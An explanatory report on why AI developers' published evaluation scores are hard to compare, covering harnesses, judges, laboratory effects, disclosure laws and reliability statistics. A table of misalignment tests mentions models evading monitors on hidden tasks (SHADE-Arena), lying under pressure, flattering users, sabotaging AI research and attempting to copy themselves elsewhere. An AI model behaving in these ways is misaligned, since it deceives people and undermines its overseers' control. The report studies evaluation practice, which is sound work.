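# Can AI developers' results on voluntary shared evaluation suites be compared?

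## What is a shared evaluation suite, and what makes results comparable?

AI developers test their models before release, and often again afterwards, to find out what a model can do and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. A shared evaluation suite, also called a test battery, is a fixed set of such tests, with rules for running and scoring them, meant for use by more than one developer. A buyer or regulator could in principle use the scores to compare two developers' models. The scores are comparable only if a difference between them reflects a difference between the models rather than a difference in how the developers tested them.

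*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) describes a traditional benchmark as a fixed test set, which researchers reuse so that evaluations stay comparable, combined with a metric that reduces performance to one score. Using the same questions is not enough to make results comparable, because the score also depends on many choices about how the test is run and scored, and whoever runs the test usually makes those choices.

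### One test item, from task to published figure

A suite that measures skill at computer security might have 100 items. In one item, the model receives a short text and a folder of files containing 2,000 lines of code for a small web server, with one flaw planted in the code. The text is an instruction to find the flaw and explain how an attacker would use it.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open files or run code, it needs a harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Laboratories A and B both use the item word for word, but their harnesses differ. Laboratory A's harness lets the model start the web server and try attacks on it, and gives it three attempts at the item. Laboratory B pastes the code into the prompt and takes the first answer.

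A run is one pass of the model through the task. The test conditions are everything the laboratory fixes before a run apart from the tasks, the judge and the order. They include the harness, the budget (how long the model may work, or how much text it may produce) and the safeguards. If the public product's protective filters are switched on, the model may refuse to explain an attack and receive a zero that has little to do with its skill. Laboratories also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to get the model's best performance. One team may spend weeks improving its prompts, while another uses the prompts supplied with the suite.

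The run produces a few paragraphs of explanation, which a judge has to score. The judge can be a program, a person or another model. A program that searches for the name of the faulty function costs almost nothing, but it would give full marks to an answer that names the function and gets the attack wrong. A security expert would catch that error, but is slow and expensive. A second model with a marking scheme is cheaper than the expert, but makes mistakes of its own. Scores can also change with the order in which the tester presents answers, items, tests or models, which is called an order effect. For example, a judge may rate an explanation higher after reading a terrible one.

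Finally, the laboratory averages its 100 item scores and publishes the result in the system card, the document that a developer issues alongside a new model. Suppose both laboratories test the same model, the model has a 40% chance of solving any item on a single attempt, and the extra tools make no difference. Laboratory B will publish about 40%. Laboratory A counts an item as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, so it will publish about 78%. The 38-point difference is a laboratory effect, the part of a score that comes from who ran the test and how, and it arises here without any cheating.

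A rough way to write this down is:

score = model + laboratory + chance

When developer A tests model 1 and developer B tests model 2, the difference between their published scores is then:

(model 1 − model 2) + (laboratory A − laboratory B) + chance

Readers want to know the first bracket, which they can work out if the second is zero, small compared with the first, or known well enough to subtract. Laboratories can estimate the second bracket by all testing the same model, called an anchor model, and comparing the scores it gets. Central running, in which one body runs the suite on every model, removes the second bracket altogether. Treating the difference as a sum is a simplification, because a harness may suit one model better than another, and then no single correction works for both.

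### What "voluntary" leaves to the developer

"Voluntary" may refer to any of three decisions that developers make about a suite, and a rule could take away one of those decisions without affecting the others.

Because the suite is voluntary, each developer decides whether to run it. Uptake is the share of developers who run the suite, out of those it was recommended to. When uptake is low, the comparison lacks results from many developers. Partial use also leaves gaps. A developer that runs only 60 of the 100 security items has in effect made a new suite, possibly an easier one, so full uptake here means running the whole suite.

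A developer may also decide how to run the suite. Laboratories A and B differ only in how they run it. Even if every developer ran all 100 items, such differences could still make the results useless for ranking models.

A developer can also decide whether to publish a result after seeing it. With 100 items and a 40% success rate, chance alone moves the score by about 5 points from one run to the next. If Laboratory B runs the suite five times and publishes its best result, that score will on average be near 46%, even with the same model, harness and judge. Withholding a result altogether does more damage, because outsiders cannot tell whether the model scored badly or was never tested.

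### What the score is for

How much comparability is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the score.

The least demanding comparison is between a developer's own models over time. The developer's effect on the scores cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, provided it used the same judge and test conditions for both models. In practice, engineers improve the harness between releases, so some of the new model's apparent progress comes from the harness. The developer can fix this without anyone else's cooperation by rerunning the old model in the new harness.

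Laboratory effects don't automatically cancel when the models come from different developers, so how large an effect is tolerable depends on the gap between the models' scores. An effect of 5 points doesn't change the ranking if one model leads another by 30 points, but it could reverse a 2-point lead. A suite can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one without showing which of the two best models is better.

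A danger threshold is a score, set in advance, above which a model needs stronger safeguards before release, say 50% on the security items. The model's score is compared with this fixed number instead of with another score, so the whole laboratory effect carries over into the verdict. The model in the example is above the threshold at Laboratory A and below it at Laboratory B. A score that is too low is the worse error, because it may put a dangerous model on the market, whereas one that is too high leads only to some unnecessary precautions. Strong elicitation therefore matters more for this purpose than uniformity, since two laboratories with the same weak harness would produce comparable but misleadingly low scores.

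A threshold on a score means little unless the score is linked to actual harm, and that link is often weak, even when scores are well elicited and comparable. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. They also combined failure rates with estimates of how often the risky situation comes up in real use, and found that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

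Developers can use thresholds without a shared suite if each picks its own test and sets its own threshold. But then "below the threshold" means something different at each company. Much of current law works this way.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Talk of voluntary suites presupposes that there is no enforcement of a common one, where enforcement means a penalty, legal or private, for not using a suite or for breaking its rules. Lawmakers have been busy enough that this needs checking. As of November 2026 the premise holds for the European Union and for the three American states with frontier AI laws, although the European wording comes fairly close to contradicting it. (Voluntary accords and a planned industry standards body are another matter.)

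Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold now under review. The evaluation clause does not specify a protocol or tool, so it does not itself establish a shared suite. It requires providers to document their adversarial testing but does not require them to publish it.

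A provider can satisfy the EU AI Act on this point by following the code of practice, complying with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or showing that it has used other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk on which providers can rely. But even if the code included a battery of evaluations, it would bind only the companies that chose to follow the code. A future harmonised standard would also be optional, though nearly all companies might follow it because it is convenient.

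The American state laws rest mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill digest on CalMatters. A company can meet this requirement by describing its approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes the arrangement as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. Some of that evidence is not public, because summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use go to the state's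 Office of Emergency Services in confidence, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same analysis gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York has amended its own law to align it with California's, with effect from 1 January 2027. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature finds that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The duties in the law are looser than that. A large frontier developer, meaning one with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million, must describe thresholds that it defines itself.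 With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. The law therefore standardises the headings developers report under, but each developer still picks its own tests. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting and publication requirements, which could eventually produce a common format for results. Requiring a common set of tests would be harder to justify under a power framed around disclosure.

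Illinois requires the most checking of the three states. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties following in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, and from 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year. Machine-readable summaries will make it easier to collect results from different companies, but a spreadsheet can list scores of 40% and 78% without showing that both came from the same model. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and has no duty to rerun any test. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match industry best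 practice.

A suite could become binding under these laws if a large developer named it in its own framework, with rules for running it. In both New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer would therefore risk these penalties if it skipped the suite or ignored the rules. It could end the obligation by removing the suite from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

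Australia may go further, but so far it has only a plan. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the proposed duties that companies allow independent evaluation of their models. There is no draft bill, start date or threshold yet, and the government has not decided what independent evaluation would involve. If one public body ran the same tests on every company's model, that would be central running required by law. If each company could choose its own evaluator and tests, there would be more outside scrutiny, but the results would be no more comparable than before.

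## How comparable are the results developers publish now?

AI developers are free to choose their own tests, and they mostly choose different ones. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose the developers for their rank on a public leaderboard and their place in Stanford University's list of notable models. The 11 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies. The announcements named 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

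A few benchmarks are widely shared. AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The next most common were GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The share falls to 24.5% for the tenth most mentioned benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. Two models can be compared on a benchmark only if both have a score. If developers chose benchmarks independently of each other, two randomly chosen announcements would both mention AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468), and the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. Comparing Western with Chinese models is harder still, since GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones.

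The 63.2% probably overstates how many tests only one company runs. Baack and colleagues left out model cards and technical reports, where developers publish many more results, so a benchmark that only one company advertised may appear in a rival's documentation. But they also counted variants of a benchmark as one unless the logic of the test differed. Two developers who gave their models different numbers of attempts at the same problems would count as sharing a benchmark, although their scores may not be comparable.

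OpenAI, for example, has changed how it tests its models on AIME. For o1, it took the majority answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and for o3 from 8 attempts. By GPT-5, it seems to have stopped using majority answers and given the model tools instead. OpenAI warned in a footnote that scores with tools should not be compared directly with scores without them.

### What the published scores leave out

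If developers published their test conditions with every score, readers could at least see how the conditions behind two results differ. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often the public record allows this. They built a database of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from leaderboards, evaluation software and outside contributors. The results come from both developers and third parties. Each combination of model, benchmark and metric counts as one entry. The database flags an entry if it lacks any of a short list of settings needed to rerun the test.

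For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. Agentic benchmarks, in which the model works through a task in many steps with tools, also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. Maximum length was missing from 95.6% of entries and temperature from 93.9%, and every agentic entry lacked both the plan and the limits.

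Developers' entries were less complete than outsiders'. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had reported results, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers' entries contained none.

That zero is probably too low. Some of the database comes from scraped leaderboards and volunteers, so it may be missing settings that developers gave in footnotes. But passing the check wouldn't prove much, because the list for ordinary benchmarks doesn't include the prompt. Two results with the same temperature and output limit could still come from quite different tests.

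Second measurements are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found differences of more than 5% between parties in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties had reported. The share rose to 51.9% among the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of these differences may be noise. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also says that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

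### SWE-bench Verified at three developers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks. In each one, the model gets a real software project's code and a description of a problem, and automated tests check whether its fix works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published scores on it, but they ran it in different ways.

| Model | Tasks | How the developer ran them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | command line, file editor and planning tool |
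| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | apparently no planning tool and no reasoning; mean of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | reasoning switched on; mean of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | maximum reasoning effort; mean of 5 trials |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | mean of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | apparently 500 | command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer; mean of 10 trials |

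The differences in the number of trials matter least in this table, even though they look large, because averaging more trials makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score from one trial would typically be off by about 1.8 points, the mean of 5 trials by 0.8 and the mean of 25 by 0.4. The real errors should be smaller, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

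The missing tasks matter more. OpenAI kept using the 477-task subset for its later models. A model that solves 80% of those tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. With Anthropic's earlier subset of 489 tasks, the range is 78.2% to 80.4%. Either range is wide enough to change the order of two models that are a point or two apart.

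Readers can't work out from the table how much the tools and reasoning affected the scores, and changes to the harness can move scores a great deal. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without reasoning and Opus 4.6 with it, so any gain between the two models may come partly from reasoning.

According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year. The remaining gaps between the best models are so small that a few missing tasks could account for them. (OpenAI has since retired the benchmark because of faulty and leaked tasks.)

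### Biological, cyber and misalignment tests

Developers publish fewer results on public benchmarks for safety than on those for capability. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the same survey, almost all the leading developers report capability results on benchmarks like SWE-bench, but their reporting is patchy on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as safety, fairness and factuality. AI News, a trade publication, describes the chapter's table of results as mostly empty. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

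A developer with an empty cell in that table may still have run safety tests. The largest companies test heavily for dangerous capabilities, often with tests they designed themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets out what nine developers had disclosed about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relied on the companies' own documents and survey answers, which it could not verify. Five of the nine described tests in all three areas, and the table lists their main tests.

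| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | attempts by 11 experts to get dangerous help, long virology tasks, VCT | 35 Cybench challenges, CyberGym, attacks on the Firefox browser | SHADE-Arena, audits of the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 350 SecureBio virology questions, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | its own hacking challenges, CVE-Bench, 15 simulated networks | deception in typical ChatGPT use, replays of internal coding work |
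| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT, LAB-Bench, open-ended questions | "key skills" challenges built with a third party | 4 stealth and 11 situational-awareness challenges |
| Meta, Muse Spark | scientific knowledge, laboratory debugging, agentic science tasks | Cybench, social engineering | sabotage of AI research, attempts to copy itself elsewhere |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | WMDP, VCT | WMDP, Cybench | MASK, flattery of the user |

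The institute found no tests in these areas for the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models it examined. Z.ai gave no details of any biological testing. It published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but presented the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

Biology comes closest to having a shared test. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Anthropic, Google and xAI used it, and OpenAI used 350 unpublished SecureBio questions on the same skill. But xAI used only the questions without images, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions included images, so xAI's score is for a different and perhaps easier set of questions. OpenAI also modified ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test from the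 research organisation FutureHouse, by requiring written answers to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but its scores can't be compared with scores on the original.

For cybersecurity, three developers used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the exercises 10 times each and published the average success rate, 96%. Meta let the model submit up to 100 answers per exercise and published a range of success rates, from success on a single attempt to at least one success in 30 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. Comparing the two companies would therefore require Meta's single-attempt figure, and even then the exercises might differ.

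The developers have no named misalignment test in common. SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and MASK measures whether it lies under pressure, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI replays past internal coding sessions to see how a new model would have behaved in them. Using these sessions probably makes the test realistic for OpenAI, but no other developer can repeat it.

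The companies' conclusions are no easier to compare. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability under its own framework. Google places Gemini 3.1 Pro below the first level of its framework, and Meta rates Muse Spark as "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. GPT-5.5 may be more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference could also come from the tests or from where each company set its thresholds. Google also changed its model after the last round of safety tests. It disclosed and described the changes, but the tests were run on a slightly different model from the one it released.

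The reports do let readers compare a company's new model with its old one. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 roughly similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than its earlier models, and Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on its stealth tests. These comparisons help a company decide whether its existing safeguards are still enough, but they do not help a regulator determine which of two companies has the more dangerous model.

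### What STREAM asks developers to report

Developers could make the differences visible without agreeing on any tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what to publish about a test of dangerous capabilities. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think it could be extended fairly easily to areas such as cybersecurity.

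Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to and which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability. It gives the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and a sample question with a response. If a model did the grading, the developer names that model and states whether anyone checked its grades against those of people or other models. The developer also identifies the exact version it tested, lists the safeguards that were active and describes its elicitation. It reports scores with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and either human results for comparison or a reason for leaving them out.

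Under the remaining items, the developer links its conclusion about risk to the results, and says what evidence would have shown the conclusion to be wrong and whether it decided this in advance. It also predicts how models will perform in the near future, reports notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results, and states how long they had to interpret them before deployment.

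Third parties can use the same checklist to grade a developer's report, and McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised example. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report of a poor test can still get a high grade.

The most useful items for comparing developers' results are those about numbers, versions and settings. If developers followed STREAM, readers would learn, for example, that xAI left out the questions with images, or that a coding score came from 477 tasks. They would then know that the laboratory effect might not be zero, but without an anchor model they still would not know how large it was.

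### Why developers test differently

Secrecy is a good reason for some of the differences. Details of a biological test could help someone misuse a model, so developers can't publish everything and let others run it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report in their place. This would give outsiders some assurance that the test was sound, although rival companies still couldn't run it. Secrecy can also affect the score. Meta ran its sensitive biological tests on an isolated cluster where the model had no external tools, and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

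Ordinary technical limits also make results harder to compare. Google left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because they need internet access. Developers can argue that a model performs best with the tools it was trained on, so a common harness would understate what some models can do.

Launch deadlines can also change how tests are run. Developers publish model reports on tight commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that many in-house teams and outside evaluators have to run and review the tests under intense time pressure. If three of ten planned runs crash in the week before a launch, a team may well publish the average of the other seven. It may then run the test ten times on the next model, or five, without anyone having decided to change the method.

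Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every model scores close to 100%, a test can't show which one is better or whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, so developers look for harder ones. Anthropic reports that recent models solve nearly all of the standard hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 has reached the top of the scale on OpenAI's own set. Anthropic kept its earlier cyber tests for Opus 4.7 so that it could compare the results with those of its Mythos model, while it looked for new measures. The wider field also changes tests quickly. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in announcements from 2025, 28.1% had come out that same year. A company that adopts new tests early and one that waits will have few tests in common, even if they eventually use the same ones.

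Baack and colleagues put more weight on marketing. They argue that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress and can relabel the same benchmark to fit that story. Only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also seem to keep reporting results on benchmarks that have been criticized. In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after this report.

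Marketing surely explains part of the pattern, but it is hard to say how much. Companies have honest reasons to advertise different strengths. One that sells coding tools, for example, will lead with coding scores. Readers can't distinguish such choices from cherry-picking using the announcements alone.

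## How can a difference between models be told from a difference between laboratories?

Laboratories that make physical measurements have the same problem. If one laboratory finds more lead in its water sample than another finds in a different sample, the first sample may contain more lead, or the first laboratory's measurements may be too high. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard ISO 5725-2, describes an experiment for measuring how much laboratories differ. Several laboratories each measure the same sample several times by the same method. Since the sample is the same, a lasting difference between the laboratories' averages has to come from the laboratories.

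Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, write out the standard's basic model:

result = general mean + laboratory effect + run error

The laboratory effect stays the same each time one laboratory repeats the measurement, while the run error changes. The amount of variation in each is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. Repeated results from a single laboratory vary only because of run error, and the standard's name for that variation is the repeatability variance. When the measurement moves to another laboratory, the laboratory effect changes as well, so the variances add up:

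reproducibility variance = laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Evaluators have tried an AI version of the experiment in joint exercises, with a model as the sample. Suppose four laboratories each run the same suite on the model five times and get averages of 55%, 60%, 60% and 65%, and the five scores within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the four averages is about 16.7. Run error accounts for only 0.8 of this (2² divided by 5 runs), so differences between laboratories account for the other 15.9, a standard deviation of about 4 points. Adding the variance within each laboratory gives a reproducibility variance of 15.9 + 4 = 19.9, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A developer that repeats its own test and publishes the spread as an error bar would report 2 points, less than half of that.

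Four laboratories are too few for a good estimate, though. The laboratory variance of 15.9 has a standard error of about 10.5 by Takeshita and colleagues' formula. In their simulations, the estimates also got worse when trials were very small or laboratories differed a lot. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an AI trial would probably have both problems.

The general mean may also differ from the true value. ISO distinguishes precision, which is how closely results agree with each other, from trueness, which is how closely their average agrees with the true or accepted value. If all the laboratories used the same weak harness, their results could have high precision and poor trueness.

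### A five-point lead on 200 tasks

Each developer usually tests its own model, not a shared one, and publishes the score. Suppose developer A reports 74% and developer B reports 69% on the same 200 tasks, a sample of all tasks of that kind. If we treat the two runs as independent, A's score has a standard error of 3.1 points (the square root of 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) and B's has one of 3.3. The standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points, so A's 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

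But the two models did the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Subtracting the results task by task removes the shared effect of getting an easy or a hard set. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends this paired comparison wherever practicable and calls it a "free" reduction in noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to more than two models. If the correlation between the models' results is 0.6, the variance of the difference falls from about 20.3 to 8.1, and its standard error to about 2.9 points. In that case the models disagree on only about 33 of the 200 tasks, and the whole lead comes from those. This calculation requires each model's result on every task, so the two averages in the system cards aren't enough.

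Suppose the laboratory effect has a standard deviation of 4 points at each developer. Including it raises the variance to 8.1 + 16 + 16 = 40.1 and the standard error to about 6.3 points. For a reader with no prior opinion of the two models, the chance that A's model is really better drops from about 96% to a little under 80%.

Adding tasks hardly helps. With 2,000 tasks instead of 200, the 8.1 shrinks to 0.8 but the two 16s stay the same, so the standard error is still about 5.7 points. No number of tasks can bring it below √32, which also rounds to 5.7. A bigger suite would make each developer's score look more precise, but readers would learn almost nothing more about which model is better.

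The 4 points are invented, and the published scores can't supply a real number, because each laboratory tested only its own model.

### Adding an anchor model

The two developers could fix this by both testing an anchor model, such as an older model that anyone can download. Suppose the anchor scores 60% at A and 54% at B. A's new model beats it by 14 points and B's by 15, which puts B ahead by 1 point and reverses the ranking.

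Subtracting one of a laboratory's two scores from the other removes that laboratory's effect, but the anchor's scores also contain random error. If the anchor's results at the two laboratories also have a correlation of 0.6, the 6-point gap between them has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If this error is independent of the error in the original comparison, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points.

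| Calculation | A's lead | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs treated as independent | 5 | 4.5 | −4 to 14 |
| Results paired by task | 5 | 2.9 | −1 to 11 |
| Paired, with laboratory effects | 5 | 6.3 | −7 to 17 |
| The same, with unlimited tasks | 5 | 5.7 | −6 to 16 |
| Adjusted with the anchor, 200 tasks | −1 | 4.2 | −9 to 7 |

So the reversal is no better established than the original lead was. It also depends on how much of the anchor gap is subtracted. Some of the 6 points is probably noise, and a statistician who knew that laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 4 points would subtract only about 4.6, leaving A ahead by 0.4. The anchor is still useful because adding tasks now makes the comparison more precise. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error of the adjusted difference would fall to about 1.3 points, provided that the adjustment is valid.

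The adjustment is valid only if each laboratory's effect on scores is the same for the anchor as for the developer's own model. Suppose B built its harness around its own model, and the harness lowers the anchor's score by 6 points but doesn't affect the score of B's model. The adjustment then wrongly adds 6 points to B's model, when A's original 5-point lead was correct. An older model from either developer would be a risky anchor because it may fit its maker's harness unusually well. Using several anchors from different companies would be safer, and if their scores shifted by different amounts between the laboratories, readers would have reason to distrust the adjustment.

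*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. One harness was the worst for all three models, and an anchor could correct for that. But another, which shows the model worked examples first, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks, so a gap triples if it grows from one task to three. An exact repeat of one combination raised its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, also a change of two tasks, so the tripling may be noise.

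### Which part of the laboratory effect depends on the model?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, was designed for questions like this. It comes from educational measurement, where researchers usually measure students, and the unwanted variation comes from the examiners and the choice of questions. For AI, the theory extends the ISO model by splitting the single laboratory effect into the effects of individual choices, such as the judge, the order and the harness.

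Each of these choices can affect scores in two ways. For example, a strict judge may lower every model's score by 5 points, and this loss cancels in a comparison if both developers use that judge. The judge may also give higher scores to one model's style of answer. This interaction between judge and model doesn't cancel even if both developers use the same judge. When each developer picks its own judge, neither effect cancels.

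The theory summarises all this in a reliability coefficient from 0 to 1, the squared correlation between the scores a test gives and the scores it would give if averaged over every possible set of conditions. With only tasks and harnesses in the model, it is:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. MT and MH are the variances of the model's interactions with tasks and with harnesses, and E is everything left over. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. As t grows, two of the error terms shrink toward zero, but MH/h doesn't. If MH is as large as M and the test uses one harness, the reliability can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks there are. A second harness raises the limit to 0.67. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the general rule that more items,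 prompt variants and repeats shrink the random error within a design, but error from the scoring method or temperature shrinks only if testers vary those too.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to about 30,900 attempts at tasks from 22 agentic benchmarks. Most of the data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses. (A model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) For each of the nine benchmarks, they estimated the reliability of two rankings. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model and harness combinations, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

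Which of the two figures matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer who will use the model in the harness that its developer tested cares about their combined performance, so the harness's contribution isn't an error. A regulator who worries about what someone could do with the model in a different harness needs the lower figure. The regulator may also be checking a score against a danger threshold, but Hardy and colleagues found that scores were considerably less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

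They also estimated how well the ranking of models in one harness would match the ranking in another. The agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce published research. These estimates are rough, because most benchmarks had results from only two harnesses and none had more than three. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% range is 0.004 to 0.577.

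Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. The projected reliability of a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of agentic work rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. About 14 tasks from each of the nine would reach 0.71 and cost $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. A shared suite with a few tasks of many kinds would therefore rank models more reliably than a large collection of one kind.

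These figures are probably too optimistic for results that developers produce themselves. Hardy and colleagues' formula for ranking models leaves out effects that raise all models' scores equally, but they point out that such effects cancel only if the models are tested under the same conditions. If A and B each use their own harness, and one harness gives every model a higher score than the other does, that difference adds to the error.

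*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares the average effects of models and harnesses, after allowing for the difficulty of the benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. This suggests that a strong model will usually beat a weak one whatever the harness. But if the scores run from 0 to 1, the gap between harnesses is still nearly 9 percentage points, more than the lead in the example above. Each harness's effect is also averaged over models, which could hide harnesses that help one model and hurt another. Testers can measure both the average effect and this interaction by running every model in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks and defines a "harness share" of the variation that includes both.

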